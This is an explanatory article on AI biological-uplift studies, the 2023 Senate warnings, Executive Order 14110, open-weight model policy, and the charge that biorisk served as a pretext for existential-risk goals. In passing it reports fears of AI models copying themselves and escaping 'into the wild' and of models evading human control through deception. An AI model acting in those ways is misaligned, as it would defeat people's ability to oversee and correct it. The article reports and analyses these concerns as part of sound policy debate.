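# AI biological uplift studies and the charge that biorisk was a pretext for existential-risk goals

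## AI, biological weapons and the policy debate of 2023

In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence, warned the United States Senate that AI models might help people make biological weapons. President Joe Biden addressed the concern in an executive order that October, and some experts wanted to go further and stop developers from releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Early in 2024 researchers published experiments in which AI gave people little or no measurable help. Some critics took the results as a sign that the warnings had served to win restrictions that their backers wanted for a different reason, the fear that AI could cause human extinction.

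### Biorisk and uplift

Biorisk is the risk of large-scale harm from biological agents. In debates about AI, the word mainly refers to a person or group deliberately using a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to prepare a biological attack.

Biological attacks have been very rare. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Transformer's survey of expert opinion, Georgetown University research fellow Steph Batalis puts the number in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, a series of letters in 2001, killed five people. One explanation is that few people have both the skill and the motive. If so, an AI that supplies the skill to people with the motive is dangerous. But Batalis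 also points out that with so few attacks, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier. If something else holds attackers back, better information may change little.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. The comparison matters because so much of biology is public. A chatbot that correctly answers an alarming question adds nothing if a search engine would have found the same answer in a minute. Several papers of 2023 reported worrying answers about pandemics but had no comparison group to show whether the chatbots had added anything. Policy writers call the same idea marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Early sceptics relied heavily on this idea. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, told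 Transformer that the sceptics underrated the difference between receiving a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

An uplift study tests the disputed claim that AI models help people make biological weapons. Researchers split volunteers, ideally at random, into one group that uses only the internet and another that also uses an AI model, then give both the same task. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 15 percent succeed with it, the estimated uplift is five percentage points, a relative increase of 50 percent. The task is a harmless stand-in for building a weapon, such as a written plan or safe laboratory work, so readers still have to judge how far success at it would carry over to the real thing. Much of that judgement concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to pass on in text. A model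 might greatly improve a user's written plan without making them able to carry it out in a laboratory.

### Who feared extinction, and why the same people worked on pandemics

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. In the AI debate, the usual fear is of a system that people can no longer control, and some of the most respected scientists in the field share it. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when machines would match human abilities. In the U.S. Senate record of the same hearing, he said they had once expected this to take decades or even centuries and now thought it could take a few years or a few decades. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described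 a decade of work on how people might keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. Executives shared the worry. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* cites an interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us".

Many of the people and much of the money behind this concern came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Effective altruists compare causes by the scale of the harm, how many others already work on it and how much an extra dollar could achieve. By these criteria, an event that might kill most of humanity is a high priority even if it is unlikely, and a higher one for those who count the generations who would never be born. Engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI are among the few threats that fit this description, so the same community took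 up both. Its largest funder in these fields was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It was funding work on pandemics and AI safety well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Outsiders could see the overlap as a campaign. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in autumn 2023, traced Open Philanthropy's money to think tanks and the salaries of congressional staff. The critics it quoted worried mainly about where lawmakers' attention would go. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from harms that existing systems already caused, such as bias and misinformation. This criticism did not depend on whether the people warning of existential danger were sincere.

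### The warnings to the Senate

In testimony to the U.S. Senate in May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). His first example of a dangerous capability was a model that could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which is a fear about control, not biology.

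Altman mentioned biology when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities that should require a licence. He asked to reply later in writing, but when Ossoff invited him to speculate, he named two: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one "that could help create novel biological agents". The remark was widely repeated, but it was an improvised example, and Altman presented no evidence that any model could help create such agents. He also told another senator that the licensing scheme was not meant for "what these models are capable of today" but for artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match people in all abilities.

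Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a fuller warning in July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) groups the risks of AI by when they might arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, while threats to humanity as a whole from autonomous systems were furthest off. Amodei asked senators to focus most on the risks that might arise in between, in two to three years, when models good at science and engineering could help people who wanted to cause destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology".

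The warning rested on six months of work with biosecurity specialists. They had asked whether current models could supply the harder steps in causing biological harm, which require knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Amodei was therefore claiming uplift relative to the internet. He reported that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that in two to three years there was "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. This put the danger between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In a spoken answer that Godsoe quotes in *US Senate pt. II*, Amodei named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim for, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

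Amodei expected such speed because the number of chips that developers used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling yearly. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the inputs to training were growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year, but they don't measure how much a model helps with biology. On that question, Amodei gave senators only a summary at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings to those who wanted more, so outsiders could not check it. A test of a 2023 model could not refute the forecast directly either, since Amodei had already called such models unreliable. A poor result could only cast doubt on the "first, nascent signs of risk" from which he extrapolated.

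Amodei wanted Congress to require that new models pass safety tests before release. The tests would give priority to national security risks such as biological misuse, but could also cover bias, copyright and whether an autonomous system could escape control. He wrote that strict standards might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He called existential risk "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant to legislate for. He thought it might be best to approach it indirectly, through nearer risks that would "serve as practice". Anyone who later suspected a hidden purpose could cite that passage, but Amodei had put it in the public record himself, along with a plain statement that he thought the biological threat was grave and close.

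The message got through. Senators of both parties expressed alarm, as TRT World reported in *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

### The executive order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its central category was the "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's three examples of such tasks were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition therefore brought both biological misuse and loss of control into federal policy.

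Companies that developed these models had to tell the government about their training plans, model security and safety test results. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, their reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. An interim rule applied these requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies and began work on a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

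These provisions required companies to report, but did not require a licence or forbid a release. The following April, a letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2024) nonetheless described the order as echoing "the concern over catastrophic risk" through its focus on these weapons and on cyberattacks.

President Donald Trump ended the reporting duties when he revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That May, Altman praised American innovation in Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) called "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. Under Trump's order of June 2026, officials decide which models are covered by assessing their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Skadden notes in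 *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the order imposes no licensing or preclearance.

### What open-weight developers stood to lose

An open-weight model is a model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", though the terms are not quite equivalent. Meta was the best-known developer of open-weight models in 2023 and released Llama 2 a week before Amodei testified.

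A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers. It can watch for suspicious use, close accounts, fix faults after release and train the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic had already taken several of these steps for biology, as Amodei told the Senate. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because other people then hold copies that they can alter and no one can recall. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security noted in his annotations to the executive order (CNAS, 2023) that modifying a finished model may cost a few hundred dollars, compared with tens of millions to train one, and that built-in refusals do not reliably survive modification. For that reason, the order counted a model as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards.

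If evaluators found that a model gave real help with biological weapons, a closed developer could add protections and keep selling it, but an open developer might have to withhold the weights and give up its business model. The case for withholding was unusually strong for biology, because a single misuse might kill a great many people before the mistake could be corrected.

Only some proposals to restrict open models rested on biology. Asked about election disinformation at the July hearing, Bengio urged governments to prevent the release of more large pretrained models. Amodei did make the biological link, warning that bad actors might repurpose open-source models once these became powerful enough. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a 2024 commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, says that some experts called for an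 outright ban on open-source language models. Altman had told the Senate in May that rules should spare open-source developers and small companies whose models fell below the threshold.

Despite that assurance, people still disagreed about who would gain from licensing. By the autumn, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a legislative framework. Raji told Politico that only some companies could cope with such a regime, which would entrench the largest. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies and leave smaller developers of less dangerous systems free. His reply holds for a small laboratory far from the frontier, but it does little to address the burden on a developer that wants to build a frontier model and give it away.

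The executive order left the question of open model weights to a public consultation run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. In 2024 the agency reported that evidence on the marginal risks of open weights was not sufficient to justify restrictions, though it kept open the option of restricting future models. By then, the argument over open models depended on measurements of uplift.

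### The question after the experiments

The first prominent measurements came in January 2024, when OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, each published an experiment that found no statistically significant uplift. These null results are weaker than a finding of no effect, because a small study can miss a real difference. ITIF nevertheless read the year's evidence as an "about-face" by the experts and a lesson in the dangers of premature regulation. Others went further and asked whether the people who gave the warnings had ever believed them.

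If experiments find little uplift, conclusions about the risk and conclusions about the people who warned of it need separate evidence. Amodei's forecast concerned models that did not yet exist. A person can also be wrong in good faith, or be right about a danger and still stress it for tactical reasons.

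## What it means to call biological risk a pretext

The pretext charge is that people cited biorisk to win policies they actually wanted because of existential risk from AI. Critics often conflate this with accusations that advocates lied about the danger, chose it because it was persuasive, misjudged the evidence or hoped to profit from the policies. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because proving one does little to prove the others.

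### Four charges

The most serious charge is that advocates did not believe in the risk. Suppose several biologists convince the director of a campaign group that chatbots could not help an attacker. She still tells legislators that chatbots may soon cause a pandemic, because she fears AI that no one can control and wants a licensing law. To prove the charge, a critic would need evidence of what she privately thought, such as an email, a colleague's account or a memo asking staff for a more frightening argument. If her group spends heavily on vaccines and disease surveillance, which do nothing to restrain AI, she probably takes pandemics seriously, though she could still doubt that AI makes them more likely.

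Strategic emphasis means stressing a risk one believes in because an audience accepts it more readily than one's main concern. Imagine a researcher who considers loss of control three times as likely as an AI-assisted pandemic and wants to prevent both. Legislators take him seriously when he talks about pandemics but not when he talks about rogue machines, so he spends nine-tenths of every meeting on pandemics. A critic could show that his emphasis was strategic by comparing how he ranks the two risks among colleagues and in public, or by finding that he had tested several messages and kept the one that worked, though neither finding would be a reason to doubt the risk of a pandemic.

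People disagree about whether strategic emphasis is wrong. The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens arguing over basic political questions should offer reasons that others can accept, even if their own deepest reasons are different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, he allowed religious arguments as long as the speaker eventually added such reasons. Some critics reply that respect for others may instead require telling them the whole truth as one sees it. Rawls's rule only partly justifies the researcher's emphasis. Rawls was responding to deep disagreement over religion and the good life, whereas a forecast about AI is a claim that legislators can question and ask experts to assess. Legislators also need to know about the forecast to judge whether the researcher will still want the law if the biological danger turns out to be small.

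Funding and conviction can also bias how sincere people judge evidence. Suppose a foundation that fears engineered pandemics pays a like-minded laboratory to test a chatbot, and volunteers obtain alarming answers. Nobody suggests a comparison group with only the internet, because everyone expected the finding. Had the answers been harmless, the foundation would have asked for a second trial with more skilful users. No one has lied, but the process could hardly have produced a reassuring result. Evidence for this charge would include studies that omit an obvious control, harsher scrutiny of reassuring findings than of alarming ones, and policy briefs that state claims more confidently than the papers they draw on.

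Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues that incentives bias advocacy and policy organisations towards worst cases, and that this is a big reason why public debate treats AI-enabled bioweapons as closer than practitioners do. Such incentives are easier to identify than their effect on a particular group. Gregory Lewis, in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), written for fellow effective altruists, suggests looking at the order in which people came to their views. Here, that would mean comparing people who feared AI before they studied biology with people who studied biology first. If only those who already feared AI end up alarmed about AI-enabled biological risk, bias becomes more likely. Lewis adds that a biased person may still be right, and that inside knowledge can produce the same pattern.

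The last charge is that the motive is commercial. Suppose a company that sells access to a closed model faces a free competitor, and its strategists calculate that a ban on releasing model weights would remove the competitor from the market. The company then endorses the ban, citing biological weapons. Good evidence for this charge would include internal forecasts of market share, or a record of supporting rules that burden rivals while opposing rules that address the same danger at the company's own expense. Even then, the chief executive might sincerely fear biological attacks, since people often believe what is profitable for them to believe. The commercial motive also fits poorly with the usual pretext charge, which concerns activists who want to slow all AI development for fear of extinction, because such a slowdown would cost the company money.

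### The argument step by step

The move from null results to bad faith usually leaves some steps unstated. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Advocates offered biorisk as a ground for restricting AI.
2. Studies found that AI models gave no uplift.
3. The advocates knew this, or should have known it.
4. They went on asking for the same restrictions.
5. So biorisk was not their reason.

Advocates did cite biorisk as a reason, but many of them, including Amodei, gave other reasons at the same time. The pretext argument is strongest against someone who based their whole case on biorisk.

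Saying that studies found no uplift overstates a null result. A null result is stronger evidence when the study has more statistical power, meaning a higher chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with 30 percent power has a 70 percent chance of missing the effect. Researchers can only test models that exist, whereas Amodei's forecast was about later ones.

The difference between present and future models mattered within months. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a December 2024 review that found no immediate risk from the models available then. The post adds that by April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different models.

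Pointing to future models can become an excuse, however. If someone always places the danger two years ahead, no experiment can prove them wrong. Amodei's forecast avoids this problem because he gave dates. Critics can fairly ask any advocate when they expect the danger to arrive and what result would change their mind.

The step about knowledge combines an accusation of dishonesty, that advocates knew there was no uplift, with one of carelessness, that they should have known. The second belongs with the charge of bent standards of evidence. No one testifying in July 2023 could have known the results of experiments published in January 2024, so those experiments bear at most on what people said afterwards.

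American judges face a similar problem when a worker claims that an employer's stated reason for a dismissal was a cover for discrimination. In the federal Sixth Circuit, an employer can defend a mistaken decision if it "reasonably and honestly" relied on particular facts, according to a report by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Because that standard requires facts as well as sincerity, an advocate who had consulted specialists for months would meet it more easily than one who had only read an alarming headline.

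Whether a null result should change an advocate's policy depends on the policy. Amodei wanted developers to test models before release. Under such a rule, a null result is a reason to release the model, but not to abolish the test. But if the only ground for banning the release of existing models' weights was that those models help attackers, and good studies show that they do not, anyone who still wants the ban should explain why.

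Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can be wrong about a danger and still believe in it. Judge Richard Posner made this distinction in *Ray Forrester v. Rauland-Borg Corporation* (2006). A company had fired Forrester after a colleague accused him of sexual harassment, and he argued that its investigation had been shoddy. Posner replied that the company's stated reason only had to be its actual reason, "not a good reason, but the true reason". Even if the colleague had invented the complaint, the dismissal would not have been pretextual as long as the company believed the complaint and acted on it.

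Posner's rule was contested, and *Death of a Rule* (2016), an article in a law journal at the University of California, Davis, describes him as later turning against the "honest belief" doctrine himself. The logical point holds despite the legal dispute. Evidence about biology and AI models can show that a warning was mistaken, but a critic needs further evidence to show what the person who gave it believed.

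Posner also held that a stated reason is a pretext if it did not lead to the employer's decision, even if the employer had it in mind. By this standard, advocates cannot answer the charge just by showing that they believed in biorisk, because the belief must also have helped motivate their advocacy. Strategic emphasis could therefore be innocent or pretextual, depending on whether the researcher in the earlier example would have cared about the law at all because of pandemic risk.

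The argument also treats biorisk and existential risk as separate reasons, which many of the people concerned do not. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who rejects the extinction argument, reported in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that he had asked people who feared extinction how it could happen, and one answer was that someone might use AI to create a bioweapon. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, gave a similar answer in 2026, naming "extinction-level bioweapons" in remarks that Simon Willison (2026) relayed on his weblog. For people who think this way, fear of extinction is part of the reason to worry about biology, so proof that they fear extinction does not show that their worry about biology was fake.

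This overlap has a limit. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) accepts that not even the best scientists could yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but raises the concern that AI will change this by advancing science in general. Experiments with novices test only a different danger, that a chatbot could help untrained people do what experts can already do. An advocate who warned legislators about novices, then switched to frontier science when the experiments gave that warning less support than hoped, would be arguing for a different claim.

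### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should move the starting probability of a hypothesis, based on how much more or less likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the example below, "pretext" means an advocate did not believe in the biorisk, and "sincerity" means the advocate did. All the numbers are illustrative.

Start with a 20 percent probability of pretext. Suppose a null result is 80 percent likely under pretext and 60 percent likely under sincerity. It is likelier under pretext because a person who invents a danger has no evidence to begin with, while a sincere person usually has some. But it is likely under sincerity too, since early models were weak, small studies miss real effects and honest people make mistakes. The probability of pretext after a null result is then:

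(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25 percent

The null result raises the estimated probability of pretext by five percentage points. Even if a null result were certain under pretext, the estimate would rise only to 29 percent, because there would still be a 60 percent chance of a null result if the advocates were sincere.

Now suppose that the advocates themselves funded the experiment and published the null result. Put the chance of this at 30 percent if they were using biorisk as a pretext, since the result undermines their case, and at 70 percent if they sincerely wanted to know. Starting from the new figure of 25 percent:

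(0.25 × 0.30) / (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70) = 0.075 / 0.60 = 12.5 percent

The probability of pretext is now lower than it was before the experiment. If the advocates had suppressed the result instead of publishing it, the same assumptions would have raised the probability from 25 to about 44 percent. How people handle a result is better evidence of their motives than the result itself, because a null result depends mainly on the model and the study's design, while people choose whether to publish it.

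A critic can reasonably dispute the 30 percent. A calculating advocate might publish an unwelcome result to gain credibility, and a funder that leaves its researchers free to publish may have made no decision about publication. If publication were equally likely with or without a pretext, the estimate would stay at 25 percent. The inference also requires that the people who published are the people under suspicion, because one organisation's candour is weak evidence of another's. Publication does not distinguish strategic emphasis from complete candour, because the advocate believes in the risk in both cases.

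### When the policy stays and the reasons change

An organisation that keeps proposing the same remedy for different dangers gives critics a better argument than the null results alone. Suppose it asks for limits on open-weight models because of election disinformation. After an election passes quietly, it asks for the same limits because of biological weapons, and after experiments find little uplift, it cites cyberattacks. Each argument might be reasonable, but people who reason from a danger to a remedy should sometimes reach a different remedy when the danger changes. If the organisation never does, the natural explanation is that it chose the remedy first.

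In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng makes a complaint of this kind about what he calls the anti-AI coalition. He cites a British group's study of which messages alarm the public. Warnings of extinction had largely failed, while AI-enabled warfare and environmental harm did better, and job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but he objects to the coalition promoting "whatever concerns they think will sway the public at a given moment". Biological weapons are not among the messages he lists, so the study shows a method of campaigning but not whether anyone used it with biorisk. A coalition's arguments can also change because different members are speaking, each of whom has held the same view throughout, so the test works only if one follows a single person or organisation over time.

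The US Supreme Court had an unusually complete record of such a case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had begun pursuing the change about a week after taking office, and contained no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted the question, thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Officials approached two other agencies before Ross himself persuaded the Justice Department to make the request. The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason seemed contrived.

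The same Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably support his decision, even though the reason he gave was apparently not his real one. Posner described the opposite case, an employer who might be wrong but believed the stated reason. The merits of the decision did not settle the question of motive in either case. The judges who found Ross's reason contrived relied on the order of events and on thousands of pages of internal material, which outsiders rarely have. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, warned that political opponents can easily produce accusations of pretext against almost any significant policy.

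The reply to the fixed-policy argument is that one policy can rest on several independent grounds. A homeowner who buys a lock to stop both burglars and a wandering toddler still has a reason to keep it after the burglars are caught. The Supreme Court accepted the general point when it said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones. Some advocates openly give more than one ground. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with extinction from AI, told Canadian members of parliament that he was worried about loss of control. In the same answer, he asked whether models that might help someone create a bioweapon should be open-source (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca).

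In *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives* (2018), Andrew Verstein found that American courts mostly choose among four tests when a person acted from mixed motives. They may condemn the person if a bad motive played any part, if it was the main motive, if it was the only one, or if the person would have acted differently without it. Courts increasingly use the last of these, the "but-for" test, according to Verstein's *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* (2018). If fear of extinction is treated as the hidden motive, the "any part" test would implicate nearly everyone in this debate, including people who stated that fear openly. The "only motive" test would implicate almost no one who also worked on pandemics. The but-for test is more useful because it requires working out whether the advocate would have backed the policy because of biological risk alone.

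A simple calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose a restriction on open models has drawbacks worth 10 units, and an advocate expects it to prevent 8 units of biological harm and 15 units of loss-of-control harm, for a net benefit of 13. If new studies cut the biological figure to zero, the net benefit is still 5, and the advocate can honestly keep supporting the restriction. But suppose the loss-of-control figure was only 6. The combined benefit of 14 justified the restriction before the studies, but the remaining 6 doesn't. This advocate should drop the policy, and continuing to support it would be a bad sign.

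Even the advocate who can honestly carry on has lost more than half of the net benefit, so one would expect some visible change, such as a narrower proposal, less urgency or more willingness to compromise. If nothing changes, either the advocate's position depended little on biological risk or the advocate has not thought it through. Lewis's essay describes a similar warning sign, in which a person accepts an important new consideration but keeps every old commitment and finds new arguments for it. The advocate's other grounds are more credible if they were stated before the null results than if they appeared afterwards.

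Lewis's main argument is that we should be suspicious of claims that one option is best for two different purposes, because the best choice for one is seldom the best for the other. He sees nothing odd in an option that is merely good for both. Safety tests before release plausibly help with both biological risk and loss of control, since both depend on what a model can do. It would be more surprising if restricting open models were the best answer to both. The alternatives for reducing biological risk include screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would do little about an AI that escaped human control. Someone who recommends the same restriction for both dangers should be able to explain why it is better than the alternatives for each.

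Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, for example, judges each argument for restricting open models separately. It argues that the danger of a hostile superintelligence can justify restrictions in advance, because society cannot safely wait for the system to reveal its plans before acting. It argues that criminal hacking with open models does not justify restrictions in advance, because the damage would be visible and limited, and governments could respond once it appeared. The post thus rejects one popular argument for restriction while accepting another, which someone collecting arguments for a policy already chosen would have little reason to do.

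## Evidence about motives: money, networks and stated reasons

Most of what outsiders know about the motives behind the biorisk warnings comes from grant records, a series of newspaper articles, and public arguments among AI safety advocates. Most of the relevant events took place before January 2024, when the first null results appeared, so suspicion of the warnings did not begin with the experiments. This evidence helps set the starting probability of a pretext in the earlier worked example, before any adjustment for a null result.

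### Politico's account of the network

Brendan Bordelon of Politico did much of the early reporting. His October 2023 article traced Open Philanthropy's money to the salaries of congressional staff. It centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy supplied Horizon's first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Within days of Bordelon's article, Lazzaro (2023) relayed the story to Fortune's readers in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, stressing the network's ties to leading AI firms.

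Horizon was one of many recipients of Open Philanthropy's money. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330 million. Some of its funding was indirect: it gave $2.7 million to Rethink Priorities, a think tank linked to effective altruism, to study AI governance, and Rethink Priorities in turn funded the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

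Funding on this scale gives a view more advocates in Washington than it would otherwise have. This does not show that the advocates are insincere, since a foundation that wants to promote a view will naturally hire people who already hold it.

In a Politico article about biology on 30 December 2023, Bordelon wrote that "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism had come to dominate how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. VentureBeat quoted the passage the following month. One anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington called the movement's funders "an epic infiltration". Other anonymous biosecurity researchers told Politico they saw little evidence that AI was adding to the biological danger. Nancy Connell, a microbiologist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent opponent of effective altruism, criticised the movement under their own names. Politico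 also published replies from Open Philanthropy head Alexander Berger, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the economist Samuel Hammond.

The anonymous researchers deserve some credit for doubting the claims before any experiment had tested them. But they doubted whether AI made an attack more likely, and a funder could have heard those doubts, disagreed and carried on in good faith. Politico published no memo or message showing that any funder privately agreed with the researchers. Readers also can't check whether the researchers were competing for the same grants or had studied AI models themselves, because they are anonymous.

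Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, objected to the claim that Washington was under outside influence. He told VentureBeat that many officials had taken up the subject years before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought those officials were being duped was wrong. Beall had a financial interest in the subject, since his company, Gladstone AI, sold AI training and testing to government, but he said it took no philanthropic money.

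Deborah Raji worried that talk of existential danger would crowd out existing harms. Hoes and Gilardi have since tested this indirectly in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, summarised in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. The finding is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about Congress, because time on its agenda is limited.

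### RAND and the executive order

Politico reported in mid-December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped to write Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy's records support the first claim. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, and its *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists another $10.5 million that October, for a total of $16 million. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, could spend both gifts at his discretion. He used them for a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

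Open Philanthropy filed both gifts in its public database under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so anyone who looked could see that it was paying RAND out of concern about AI. Neither record mentions biology. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the work on the order Biden signed on October 30, but the April gift could have.

RAND and its critics disagreed about how much of the order RAND had written. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the competing accounts in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which contains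 the reporting requirements for dual-use models. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee.

This overlap is good evidence of influence, though not of concealment. Alstott made his recommendations at a public hearing on 19 September 2023, nearly six weeks before the order, so senators could have questioned him about his reasons. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that another RAND spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, defended the work as part of RAND's ordinary business of doing and sharing research. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, similarly defended his own position, saying that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior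 White House staff" and that Trump had also used the law under which the government hired him.

Members of both parties were uneasy about RAND. On 14 December 2023, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about the AI Safety Institute it was setting up. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists four more signatories, two from each party. VentureBeat linked congressional concern at the time to a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

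Cruz argued that the order's talk of safety was a cover for controlling what Americans could say online, and he tied RAND to it through government contracts for research on misinformation. He looked at many of the same grants, jobs and board seats as the people who suspected an existential-risk agenda, and inferred a different hidden motive. Such records can show who was in a position to shape the order, but they don't establish its purpose.

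Some RAND staff shared the biological worry. In December 2023 Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher with close ties to effective altruism, told VentureBeat that within two years AI models might plausibly matter for national security, for example through misuse to develop biological weapons. His colleague Marek Posard, a military sociologist, thought that neither effective altruism nor the rival movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible was "particularly helpful". He invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda at RAND, "because it is not set up to do that". Posard's confidence in his employer is weak evidence of its independence, but within weeks RAND published one of the null results that critics would use against the biorisk warnings. If RAND had existed to supply its funder with alarming findings, it would have had good reason to withhold that result.

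### Who stood to profit

Cruz also accused RAND of serving AI companies that would benefit from the order. Matheny had sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that oversees the company. In September 2024 Cruz wrote as though Matheny were still a member, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny left at the end of 2023. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

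The couple's fortune included Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, a closed developer that might gain from strict rules on open models. In 2025, when the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million, he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. But there is no record of the stake affecting a grant, and Open Philanthropy began giving large sums to biosecurity before Anthropic existed.

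Other companies kept their weights private without citing biological risk. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst told VentureBeat that his company protected its weights because losing them would be a business risk, and that he did not regard language models as an existential threat. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs gave trade secrecy as the reason and doubted that weights were "the key enabler of bad actors". Both companies competed with Anthropic and OpenAI and had little reason to flatter them. A closed developer therefore did not need biorisk to justify its own secrecy, although it would still need an argument of that kind to justify a law forcing others to be closed too. There is public evidence of a commercial motive for exaggerating biorisk, but no sign that anyone acted on it.

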